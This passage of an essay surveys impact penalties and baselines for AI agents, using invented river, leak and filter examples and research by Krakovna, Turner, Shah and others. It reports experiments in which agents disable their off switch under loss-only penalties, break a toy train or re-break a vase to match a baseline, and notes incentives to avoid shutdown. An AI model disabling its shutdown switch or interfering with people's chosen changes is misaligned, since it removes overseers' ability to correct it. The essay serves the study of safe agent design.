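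People chose some parts of the default course. In an office, for example, they chose where to put the desks, but nobody chose the leak. A designer can easily defend penalizing an agent for moving the desks, but the same penalty applies to moving the files out from under the leak. To separate the two cases, someone would have to go through the office and identify which parts of its current state people chose.

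The claim about local optima is strongest for the world as a whole. Suppose the default course has 20 independent features, each with an even chance of being at its best value. The chance that all 20 are at their best is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so some improvement is almost always possible. But an agent won't necessarily make it. Away from a local optimum, a small change in one direction helps about as much as an equal change in the opposite direction hurts, so an agent that changed things at random would do roughly as much good as harm. A penalty that stopped all such changes would therefore make little difference on average. Its defenders have to assume that side effects do more harm than good on average, and its critics need a reason to think it blocks improvements the agent would otherwise have made.

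### A river and three plans

This example does not come from the literature. An agent runs a factory beside a river. The river's contamination is 50 and will stay there if the agent does nothing. The agent has three plans for the same task, each worth 10. One leaves the contamination at 50, one lowers it to 30 and one raises it to 70. The penalty is 0.1 per unit of change in contamination.

| Plan | Contamination | Score without a penalty | Score with a symmetric penalty | Score with a loss-only penalty |
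| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the river alone | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean it | 30 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Pollute it | 70 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

With the symmetric penalty, cleaning and polluting tie, and the agent leaves the river alone. With a loss-only penalty that counts a rise in contamination as the loss, the agent may clean the river but has no reason to. (The example uses contamination itself as the deviation measure. Relative reachability and attainable utility would register the river only through what the agent could still do there, but they too are zero at the baseline.)

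Given the reversal test, the designer would say that it would be bad for the river to end at 70 and good for it to end at 30. Because the designer doesn't reject both changes, they show no status quo bias about the river. The scoring rule ranks 50 highest, but it has no beliefs that could be biased. The designer has to defend adopting a rule that ranks these three plans in an order they would reject.

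That can be a sensible decision. An office might forbid staff to touch the thermostat because the rule prevents more trouble than it causes, even though it will sometimes preserve a bad temperature. Whether a symmetric penalty also prevents more trouble than it causes depends on which plans the task favours. Suppose that the polluting plan is worth 11 because dumping waste saves money, and the cleaning plan is worth 9 because cleaning takes effort. Without a penalty, the agent pollutes. With a symmetric penalty, leaving the river alone scores 10, polluting scores 9 and cleaning scores 7. The penalty prevents the pollution without preventing any cleaning, since the agent was never going to clean the river.

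Suppose instead that cleaner water is better for the machinery, so that cleaning is worth 11 and polluting 9. An agent with no penalty cleans the river. With the symmetric penalty, cleaning scores 9 and loses to leaving the river alone, which still scores 10. The penalty has prevented an improvement that the agent would have made just by pursuing its task. A loss-only penalty gives the better result in both cases, because the agent leaves the river alone when pollution is profitable and cleans it when cleaning is. The designer therefore has to justify making the penalty symmetric, as well as using one at all.

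### The reply that the baseline is only what happens by default

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Victoria Krakovna posted as Vika on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares ways of choosing a baseline. In a July 2020 comment, a reader, adamShimi, raised a version of this question by asking whether an impact measure should also give the baseline a value. Sometimes the default is what should happen, and sometimes it is what should not, as when a car on its present course will kill a pedestrian. The agent should act differently when the default is bad, and changes should be penalized only when it is good.

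Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to indicate "what happens by default", not what should happen. Its role is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment, which designers of impact measures generally try to avoid.

The commenter still objected that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna answered that impact measures don't make such judgements. She compared doing nothing with never having been deployed, and said that if someone dies while an agent is not in use, the death is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact. She thought the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility. Alex Turner, who had introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, asked how you know what should happen.

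The comparison with an agent that nobody deployed suits a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, but it suits the stepwise baseline less well. Krakovna herself criticizes the stepwise baseline with the example of a car that is moving because the agent accelerated. The coming collision becomes part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake. Her reply is stronger for a leak or a polluted river that was there before the agent.

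### The baseline as a reference and as a target

Even there, the reply justifies only one of the baseline's two roles. As a reference, the baseline lets the designer work out what difference the agent made. The cleaning plan changes the river's contamination by −20 and the polluting plan changes it by +20, which anyone can establish without deciding whether contamination is bad. Without such a reference, the agent might lose reward for waste from another factory upstream.

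The designer makes the baseline a target by subtracting the size of that difference from the agent's reward. For a given success at the task, the score is then highest when the difference is zero. Krakovna's reply explains why the designer needs to know that the plans differ from the default by −20 and +20, but not why the agent should lose 2 points for each. The penalties are equal because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, which discards its sign.

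The vase experiment shows that this question has practical consequences. Identifying who rescued the vase doesn't require it to break, but the penalty made the inaction baseline a target, so the agent put the vase back on the belt to break.

Other researchers use doing nothing as a reference without making it a target. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives several examples. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model excessive optimization and plot an agent's performance relative to the result of no optimization, as do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Kosoy's proposal for agents that can hand decisions to a human uses as its baseline the expected performance of an agent that always does so. In these cases, doing better than the reference counts as an improvement.

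So a designer needs some further reason to ignore whether a change is good or bad. Turner's question suggests that the designer may not know which it is. Such ignorance is implausible for contamination but quite plausible for most of what an agent might affect. A higher water level, for instance, irrigates one farm and floods another. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more readily about how large a change is than about whether it is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful. If people disagree about size, a cautious designer can use the largest estimate anyone gives.

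Naiff and Goel also compare the trade-off between value and impact to an investor's trade-off between return and risk. If a model predicts that someone might commit a crime, restraining that person has a high impact but only debatable, perhaps slightly positive, value, so the agent should leave the person alone. This is a good reason not to act when the value of an action is small or doubtful, but a much weaker reason to leave the river at 50, because the benefit of cleaning it is neither small nor doubtful.

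The designer's ignorance is also only a partial excuse, because measuring the size of a change already requires some judgement of what matters. Naiff and Goel illustrate this with an argument by Stuart Armstrong. An agent might calculate that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If it measured impact by the mass displaced, killing all humans would be trivial compared with that shift. Someone therefore has to tell the agent to count human lives and not the positions of planets. A designer who knows enough to count contamination as an impact will usually know which direction is worse, so recording the direction takes little extra work.

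Attainable utility avoids the list by using randomly generated goals, and no one can say whether it would be good or bad for the agent to become better at pursuing any one of them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a recent attempt to develop the method, argues that actions with large effects on many auxiliary objectives are likely to have large effects on the true objective too. This argument concerns only the size of effects, so it gives a designer reason to be wary of large effects only if the designer also believes that they tend to be bad. The paper replaces the agent's ability to earn rewards with scoring functions of any kind, and it replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees about how often violations occur. A designer could in principle choose scores that reflect what people value, but would then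 need to know what that is.

Turner and colleagues offer a better answer. They treat reward specification as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, see what the agent does, and correct the function. An early mistake matters most if it makes the correct objective unattainable later. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes a little time, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting its reward won't repair the equipment. To keep the total loss over the game low, the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the objective the designers eventually settle on.

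On this account, the designers don't have to claim that 50 is the best level of contamination, because they can notice the dirty river after the first round and make cleaning it the task in the second. Bostrom and Ord allow this kind of explanation, since a person can admit that the present value isn't best and still have a reason not to change it yet. But the explanation supports penalizing changes that make correction harder, and cleaning the river to 30 in the first round would not stop the designers from correcting the agent in the second. For rivers, at least, the argument seems to favour a loss-only penalty.

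### What counts as a loss?

To use a loss-only penalty, someone must decide what counts as a loss. In the river example, calling the change "contamination" already classed it as a loss. Lindner and colleagues show what can go wrong when the measure leaves out that judgement. They imagine an AI system running a chemical plant that can make its product by many reactions, each with its own mixture of waste. The system earns reward in proportion to the rate of production and loses reward for the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant is not running. Some of the waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic.

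Suppose that one reaction releases 5 kilograms of mostly toxic waste and another, at the same rate of production, releases 20 kilograms of oxygen. The system chooses the toxic one because the penalty measures mass, which is the wrong thing to measure whatever the summary function. Lindner and colleagues point out that changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. Making the penalty count only losses wouldn't help either. Both reactions release more waste than an idle plant does, so a designer who counted every extra kilogram as a loss would get the same result.

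In Lindner and colleagues' other case, which has the opposite problem, the system finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while it works. They think it should do this, but an impact penalty would encourage it not to interfere. A loss-only penalty that counted less carbon dioxide as a gain would remove this obstacle, but the system would then be indifferent between removing the gas and leaving it, like the agent that scores 10 whether or not it cleans the river. Lindner and colleagues concede that such very good surprises may be unlikely. They also note that a designer could build values into attainable utility by choosing its reward functions carefully instead of at random. But choosing functions that are right in every state of the world is the hard problem that led designers to impact penalties.

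A loss-only penalty can also favour the default course. Most changes bring both gains and losses, and Bostrom and Ord identify loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as one source of status quo bias. A loss-only penalty gives gains no weight, so they count only if the task reward includes them. Suppose that cleaning the river means closing a footpath, a loss measured at 5 units. The cleaning plan now scores 10 − 0.5, or 9.5, so the agent leaves the contamination at 50. The improvement of 20 units does not offset the loss of 5 because the formula sets every gain to zero before adding up.

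What counts as a loss also depends on the reference point. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as people saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When the same outcomes were described as people dying, 78% chose the gamble. Bostrom and Ord explain that the wording about deaths assumes a reference state in which nobody dies, so the deaths appear as losses.

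A loss-only penalty on deaths would similarly depend on the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, in which all 600 people die, an agent would lose no reward whether it did nothing or saved them all. If the baseline is instead the starting state, in which all 600 are alive, doing nothing incurs the largest possible penalty, even though the deaths and the summary function are the same. Combining a loss-only penalty with an inaction baseline therefore removes the penalty for rescuing people but still gives the agent no reason to rescue them.

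### The off-switch experiments

Designers have good reason to penalize one kind of gain, the options an agent gets by disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties in a gridworld borrowed from Turner and colleagues, where the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under every loss-only version of relative reachability and attainable utility, but left it alone under the symmetric versions.

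The baseline here is shutdown, so a loss-only penalty ignores everything the agent gains by avoiding it. In a world of four states, suppose the agent can reach none after shutdown and three after disabling the switch. Disabling the switch makes no state less reachable than it would be after shutdown, so the loss-only penalty is 0. The symmetric penalty also counts the three states gained, so it is 3/4 before scaling.

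This result comes from one small environment, and Krakovna and colleagues report that it did not hold in another, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts did not work in the off-switch world, but Turner and colleagues had tested that baseline. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The agent could not both leave the switch alone and complete its task, and the best outcome was for it to leave the switch alone. The symmetric version of attainable utility achieved this, but an otherwise identical version that penalized only decreases did not.

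Symmetry alone was not enough to keep the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with one point for each step and a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Waiting for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch a step later. A penalty that compares the two actions directly is therefore only 1. With inaction rollouts, the penalty instead compares disabling the switch with waiting until somebody shuts the agent down, and it is far larger. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, a version that learned without a model, and so without rollouts, disabled the switch unless the weight on the penalty was above 1.

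Experiments that use the starting state as the baseline give conflicting results. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that the starting-state version of their penalty disabled it at ordinary penalty weights. In the 2020 exchange, adamShimi proposed comparing the outcome of each action with the current state, which would count a pedestrian's death as a large impact. Turner liked the idea but warned that it would create strong incentives to avoid shutdown. If the agent is on and able to stay on in the baseline, letting itself be switched off counts as a large change.

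These experiments give the designer a reason to use a symmetric penalty without assuming that the default course is best. Shutting down an agent may be bad for the task, but people need to be able to do it when they have specified the agent's reward wrongly. This reason applies to increases in the agent's own power but not to the river, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing increases as well as decreases can hinder desirable change more than penalizing decreases alone.

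A designer might therefore want a symmetric penalty on the agent's abilities and a loss-only penalty on everything else. The general formula already has a separate weight for each source of value, and it could also have a separate summary function for each. With attainable utility, however, the two kinds of gain are hard to separate. If the agent cleans the river, it may become able to farm fish there, and the formula treats this increase in its abilities the same as an increase from escaping shutdown.

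Naiff and Goel report an argument by Armstrong that an agent can avoid the symmetric version's penalty on increases in its own abilities by building another agent, because the measure does not count what the other agent can do. This trick doesn't defeat a penalty on decreases. But Naiff and Goel add that a sufficiently powerful agent could do drastic things to the world and still keep its ability to achieve its goals, and a penalty only on decreases would miss that damage.

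### Scoring the direction of change

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* offers a test of what a loss-only penalty does when a person needs help. Its setting comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang breaks a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 at every step. It can smash vats, one of which may hold a trapped person, but nothing in the task reward mentions vats or people. The penalty is a loss-only version of attainable utility:

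(1/N) Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

where Qᵢ(s, a) estimates how much the agent could collect under random reward function i if it took action a now, and ∅ is the no-op.

In one layout, the vat with the person inside stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get through, and so rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes near the end of training. With the loss-only penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%, and it was 0.2% or less in the three other layouts with a trapped person. The agent now protected the vats, as the penalty intended, but it stopped rescuing people because a rescue requires breaking a vat and a freed person does not count as a gain. The footpath by the river has the same structure, with much less at stake.

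The researchers corrected this with a second term, which they describe as empathy. It uses the same estimates but puts the other person's position in place of the agent's:

(1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅))

The empathy term has no absolute value or minimum, so the agent gains reward when an action leaves the person better off than the no-op would and loses reward when it leaves them worse off. With both terms in place, the agent rescued the person in at least 99.5% of episodes in all four layouts. In a simple layout with nobody trapped, it left 99.2% of the vats intact. The no-op is still the reference in the empathy term but no longer a target, because the agent's score keeps rising as the person's situation improves beyond it.

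The agent can estimate the person's situation only because the experiment makes the two alike. An agent that walks into a vat also gets stuck, so it can learn from its own experience that being in a vat is bad. It has no experience of being a fish in a contaminated river or a customer who likes sushi. Because the agent doesn't know what people want, the term relies on the assumption that whatever limits the agent also limits them.

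Designers who can already measure good outcomes have an easier task. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times its rate of harm. Harm is measured relative to a reference action, which the designer specifies in advance or takes from a baseline policy. For example, surgery for early-stage disease can cause complications that leave patients with a worse quality of life than a less invasive treatment would. Improvements count in full as part of the outcome, and the penalty gives extra weight to the risk of harm. This is possible in medicine because doctors can say what a good result is, whereas impact penalties are for the parts of the world about which the designer has said nothing.

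Lindner and colleagues describe an impact penalty as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward that concerns the agent's surroundings. They suggest that when the penalty is high, the agent could ask the designer for feedback instead of having its reward reduced. The baseline would then serve only as a reference. In the factory, the cleaning plan and the polluting plan would each prompt a question, since each changes the river by 20 units, and the designer could approve one and forbid the other. The designer would have to answer only once about contamination, but until then the agent would presumably leave the river at 50.

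## The double reversal test and the choice between baselines

So far, the river has stayed at 50 whenever the agent did nothing, so the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines all had the same value. The designer's choice between them starts to matter when the river changes for reasons other than the agent's actions.

Bostrom and Ord based their double reversal test on a similar difference, between a parameter's present value and the value it would take if nobody intervened. These two senses of "status quo" match baselines that designers of AI agents use, though Bostrom and Ord weren't writing about AI agents. A starting-state baseline stays fixed at the values the world had at the start, while an inaction baseline changes as the world changes on its own.

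"If nobody intervenes" could mean from the beginning or from now on. In the story of the poisoned water, people who have had the gene therapy preserve the default by leaving the water alone from now on. The stepwise inaction baseline also assumes inaction from now on. The plain inaction baseline would compare the treated population with one that never had the therapy, whose intelligence fell while the poison lasted and then recovered to its original level.

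### A leak and a filter

This extension of the river example is also invented. A pipe upstream cracks, and the leak will raise the contamination from 50 to 70. The agent can install a permanent filter that removes 20 units, which would hold the river at 50. Later the leak stops. Without a filter, the river would return to 50, but with the filter it will fall to 30 unless someone removes the filter or dumps waste. None of this affects the agent's task. As before, the penalty is symmetric, at 0.1 per unit of difference from the baseline. The designer uses inaction rollouts so that the stepwise version also registers slow changes.

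The table gives the penalty for each choice, with the resulting contamination in brackets.

| Baseline | Leak starts: install filter (50) | Leak starts: do nothing (70) | Leak stops: leave filter (30) | Leak stops: remove filter (50) | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Installs the filter, then removes it |
| Inaction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Doesn't install it, and removes it if it has |
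| Stepwise inaction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Doesn't install it, but leaves it if it is there |

The starting-state baseline is 50 throughout. The inaction baseline is 70 during the leak and 50 afterwards. The stepwise inaction baseline is also 70 when the leak starts, but it is 30 when the leak stops, because doing nothing then means leaving the filter in place. The starting-state and inaction penalties recur at every step while the state differs from the baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* cites this accumulation as a reason to prefer the stepwise version.

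Most people would presumably install the filter and leave it there, but none of the three penalties leads to both choices. An agent with a symmetric penalty prefers whichever outcome is nearer the baseline. It will install the filter only if the baseline during the leak is below 60, halfway between 50 and 70, and will leave it in place afterwards only if the baseline is by then below 40. The starting-state baseline meets only the first condition, the stepwise baseline meets only the second, and the inaction baseline meets neither.

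A designer could meet both conditions by fixing the baseline at 30, but that would specify how clean the river should be, not what happens by default. In the comments on Vika's 2020 post, Turner suggested a less direct way to do something similar. The designer would train a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that the baseline reflects "what should happen normally". If that policy would fit a filter when a pipe leaks and otherwise leave equipment alone, the baseline would be 50 during the leak and 30 after it. The agent would then do what most people want, but only because the designer had trained the right answer into the baseline.

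The starting-state agent acts twice to keep the river at 50, whereas the stepwise agent never acts. Ritov and Baron looked for the same difference in people to separate status quo bias from omission bias. To check whether the stepwise agent leaves the filter in place only because that takes no action, suppose the filter will shut down when the leak stops unless someone presses a button. People would presumably press it, to get a river at 30 instead of 50. An agent using any of the three baselines would not. If nobody presses the button, the river returns to 50, so the stepwise baseline is now 50 as well.

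The example shows that the penalty for the same outcome depends on the baseline. If the filter holds the river at 50 while the leak is running, the agent's penalty is 0 with the starting-state baseline and 2 with either of the others, although everyone agrees on how the river got to 50. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes this dependence part of its definition of harm. A question about harm has to specify a default action or policy, much as a medical trial has to specify what the control group receives. The paper offers no general method for choosing the default. It considers removing the dependence by taking the greatest harm over all possible defaults, but finds this undesirable in every example it explores. This would not help with the river either, because the largest penalty in each of the table's four columns is 2, and an agent that used only the largest penalty would have no preference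 among its choices.

### Parameters that suit each baseline

Each of the three patterns of behaviour is right for some parameter. A starting-state baseline suits height, which Bostrom and Ord give as an example of a parameter that people may have good reason to hold steady. People may also have good reason to hold the river's water level steady, because they have built wharves to suit it. A pump that keeps the level up during a drought is useful, but someone should turn it off when the drought ends, before the wharves flood. An agent with a starting-state baseline would run the pump during the drought and turn it off afterwards.

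The inaction baseline suits changes that people want. An agent should not stop a customer from eating, and if it has taken the customer's dish, it should return the dish. The stepwise baseline suits changes that nobody asked for but that people have since adapted to. Suppose an agent has built an unnecessary weir across a river, and people now moor houseboats in the calm water behind it. The agent should leave the weir in place, even though it should not have built it.

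A designer who uses one baseline for everything is therefore guessing which kind of parameter the agent will mostly affect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a simulated environment for studying side effects, finds a drawback in each of the three baselines and says that which one is best for training is an unsolved problem. It warns that the stepwise version may predispose agents to inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act", as in the cracked pipe example. For testing, the paper recommends comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent. This choice is easier to defend because a tester only measures against the baseline and doesn't train the agent to match it.

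### Counting only losses from the starting state

A loss-only penalty with the starting-state baseline leads the agent to install the filter and leave it in place. During the leak, the agent is penalized 2 points for doing nothing and none for installing the filter. After the leak, it can leave or remove the filter without penalty, since neither raises the contamination above 50. Removing the filter takes some effort, so the agent leaves it in place. Loss-only penalties with the other two baselines would not lead the agent to install the filter, because a river at 70 is no worse than their baseline.

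This success is limited because the penalty protects the river's original condition but not any later improvement. If the filter needed someone to press a button to keep running, the agent would let it shut down, because a return to 50 is not a loss relative to the starting state.

The more serious problem is that the agent is penalized for every loss since it started, no matter who caused it or why. Suppose the town votes to dredge the channel for larger boats, which will stir up mud and raise the contamination to 55 for a summer. The agent loses 0.5 points at every step unless it prevents the rise, which it could do by disabling the dredger. This is interference, and ignoring gains does not prevent it. With this baseline, the agent in the sushi experiment by Krakovna and colleagues interfered under both symmetric and loss-only penalties.

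The designer could tell the agent which losses people have chosen, so that it would counteract the leak and tolerate the dredging. But neither a measurement of contamination nor a count of the states the agent can reach contains that information. Someone would have to supply it for each kind of loss, and a general impact penalty was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

### The date on which the agent started

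The example assumed the agent was already running when the pipe cracked. Suppose instead someone switches it on a year later, when the river has reached 70, so the starting-state baseline is 70. With a symmetric penalty, the agent refuses to install the filter, and when the leak stops, it has a reason to dump waste to keep the river from recovering. With a loss-only penalty, it lets the river recover but still has no reason to install the filter.

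The inaction baseline depends on the start date too. Suppose an engineer rewards the agent for installing the filter in March and for keeping it running until the leak stops in June. If the agent has run continuously since February, its baseline in June is a river at 50 with no filter, and it loses 2 points at every step until it removes the filter. If someone restarted the agent in April, the filter was already there when it started, so its baseline in June is a river at 30. It would then lose 2 points at every step if it removed the filter, so it leaves the filter in, even though the river is the same in both cases.

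Lindner and colleagues give a case in which the baseline's safety depends on its start date. If the initial state is the moment an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from then on can cause a crash. If the agent had started in a parked car, doing nothing would leave it parked.

The agent can't have caused anything before its start date, which justifies using that date to work out what the agent has done. A defender of the inaction baseline could reply that the date is therefore not arbitrary, but this doesn't explain why a restart should cancel the penalty for what the agent did before the restart.

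### Resetting the baseline on purpose

Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggests a reset that does have a rationale, in which the inaction baseline restarts from the current state each time the agent receives a task reward. This requires rewards to be rare, with no small ones added by the designer for partial progress. In the vase experiment, the new baseline would begin with the vase already off the belt, so the agent would have no reason to put it back. The filter would also stay if the agent received a reward for installing it. But if the agent fitted the filter as a by-product of a longer job, its behaviour would depend on whether a reward happened to arrive before the leak stopped.

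Naiff and Goel consider using a limited period instead. The agent plans a fixed number of steps, compares the plan with doing nothing over the same steps, and then starts the comparison again. They think this may be a reasonable compromise, because an agent would clean up after itself in the short term without reversing changes that people have come to rely on. In the river example, however, the agent would have a reason to remove the filter if the leak stopped within the period, but not if it stopped a day after the period ended.

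Shrinking the period to a single step gives the stepwise inaction baseline, which *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* describes as "reset every turn". The agent never has a reason to undo anything, including things it should undo. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, but from the next step the breakage is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

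A good baseline would have to treat the filter, which should stay, differently from the open door, which should be closed. Lindner and colleagues propose that an agent should undo what was only a means to completing the task, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of having completed it, such as an unbroken vase. They would identify these consequences from a causal graph of the environment, but they admit that it is unclear how to do this for tasks without a definite goal state.

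The proposal works for the door and the vase. But suppose the agent installed the filter only because its factory needed clean water to finish an order. The filter was then a means to the task, so under the proposal the agent should remove it once the order is complete. The people downstream would rather keep it because it makes the river cleaner, whatever the agent's reason for installing it.

Krakovna's other remedy keeps the plain inaction baseline and continues to reward the agent for as long as its task remains done. If the task is to keep the river filtered, a reward of 3 points at every step would outweigh the penalty of 2, and the agent would leave the filter in place. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Rewarding the agent after the work is finished also gives it a reason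 to avoid shutdown.

### Whose filter is it?

These comparisons assume that installing the filter and leaving it there is the best outcome. That judgement about the river doesn't settle whether the agent may install the filter. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a society decides about its own water and its own brains, whereas the factory's agent would alter a river that other people own and use. Someone could agree that a river at 30 is better than one at 50, and that all three symmetric penalties rank the outcomes badly, but still want the agent to report the leak to the water board and leave the filter to the board.

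## Reasons to favour what already exists

Someone who wants the water board to decide about the filter can defend restraint without claiming that the river is best at 50. Designers of impact penalties more often rely on the premise that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) extended this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* by showing how a robot could infer what people want from the state of the room it starts in.

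### Inferring preferences from a room

In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

Suppose four of the ten routes across the room run over the vase, and Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she picked her routes at random, the vase had a 0.6¹⁰ chance of surviving, or about 0.6%. If she was avoiding the vase, its survival was almost certain. The intact vase is therefore about 165 times more likely if she cares about it. A carpet would look the same whether or not Alice likes to walk on it, so the robot learns little about that preference from the carpet.

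Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to all the features of a room at once. A candidate reward function gives each feature a weight, such as −1 for every broken vase. For each candidate, the algorithm works out how Alice would have behaved if that was what she wanted. It assumes that she nearly always picks the best action when the choice matters a lot to her and acts almost at random when it matters little. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that lead to the state the robot observes:

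p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

Here θ is the set of weights and s₀ is the robot's starting state. The algorithm searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable. The robot then pursues a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and its task reward.

Shah and colleagues think the same idea explains why the inaction baseline is appealing. If people have already optimized the starting state, acting is more likely to spoil it than doing nothing. But they object that a penalty based on this baseline discourages every side effect, whereas a robot that knows what Alice wants can avoid the bad ones and allow the good ones.

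They compared their method with three others in small gridworlds. One agent had only the task reward, one also had a penalty for any deviation from the starting state, and one had a relative reachability penalty with an inaction baseline and no discounting.

| Environment | Task reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
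| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no task reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task reward mentions the train | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task reward doesn't mention it | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never came near | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

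The agent with the starting-state penalty broke the toy train immediately to stop it from moving, which is another case of interference. In the apple environment, the robot that inferred preferences saw two apples in a basket and concluded that Alice wanted apples picked, so it picked more. In the battery environments, the train stops after ten steps unless someone puts in a new battery, and using up a battery counts as a side effect under both penalties. The robot that inferred preferences saw that the train was running and one of the two batteries was gone, so it kept the train running. (It also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, since that would explain the missing one almost equally well.)

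The last row shows an advantage of penalties. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the inferring robot couldn't tell from its survival whether she cared about it, and walked through it. Both penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on evidence that anybody values it. A penalty on change can therefore protect things before anyone has had a reason to show that they value them. The inferring robot also avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken it. However, the evidence comes from a few simple grids, and Shah and colleagues gave their robot a correct model of each environment and a list of relevant features, which they admit is unrealistic.

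### When the arrangement is a poor guide

The algorithm infers what people want from the current state of the world, so it tends to rate that state highly. Shah and colleagues note that the inferred reward will very likely give s₀ the highest possible score, since the algorithm assumes that Alice reached s₀ by pursuing that reward. The reversal test calls for a reason why the room should be so close to its best state. The reason here is that people's choices shaped the room, which resembles the appeal to natural selection that Bostrom and Ord accept for the size of the human heart and fails under similar conditions.

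One such condition is that nobody chose the state of affairs, as with a leak. In that case, inferring preferences may work better than a penalty. In the toy train experiment, the robot gave no weight to the train's position because nothing Alice might want would help explain it. Similarly, a robot that knows Alice can't repair roofs should infer nothing about her preferences from a wet ceiling. It would have no reason to repair the roof, but it would lose no reward for doing so. A symmetric penalty with a baseline that includes the leak would reduce its reward for the repair.

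The algorithm can also overlook good things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the oxygen is there in spite of what people do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. A penalty on change would still protect the oxygen. Shah and colleagues consider such oversights a minor problem for household robots but possibly an important one for more capable systems.

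People also arrange things at one another's expense. If a river is dirty because a factory upstream saves money by dumping waste in it, the river's condition reflects what the factory's owner wanted. A robot that treated everyone along the river as one person might conclude that people don't mind dirty water. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling an environment as the work of several people with different goals. This might help the robot work out whose goals led to the dumping, but not whether the owner's wishes should count for more than those of the people who drink the water.

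Even an arrangement that once suited everybody can become outdated. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a sweet tooth, which helped people survive when food was scarce and now contributes to obesity and diabetes. Similarly, an office may still have a filing cabinet in front of its only window years after the staff stopped using paper files. The longer the cabinet stays, the more it looks as if the staff want it there.

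Shah and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave the algorithm a wrong figure for how long Alice had been acting. If the figure was too high, the robot still inferred what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is better evidence that Alice cares about it. But the robot became worse at inferring what she wanted done. If Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, she apparently doesn't care much about them. By the same reasoning, if a river has stayed at 50 for twenty years, it would look as if nobody wants it cleaned, even if nobody could have cleaned it until last month.

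### Random changes and informed ones

Even in a badly arranged office, an unplanned change may be more likely to do harm than good. A model from genetics shows why. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Another point represents the best combination of traits, and a mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction.

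The same geometry can describe an office with n features. Let z be its distance from the best arrangement and r the size of a random change. After the change, the squared distance from the best arrangement is

z² + r² − 2zr·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the straight line to the best arrangement. The change is an improvement only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to a right angle from any given line. More exactly, cos θ is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability of an improvement is therefore about

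1 − Φ(r√n/2z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For an office with 100 features at a distance of 1 from the best arrangement, the results are as follows.

| Size of the random change | Probability that it helps |
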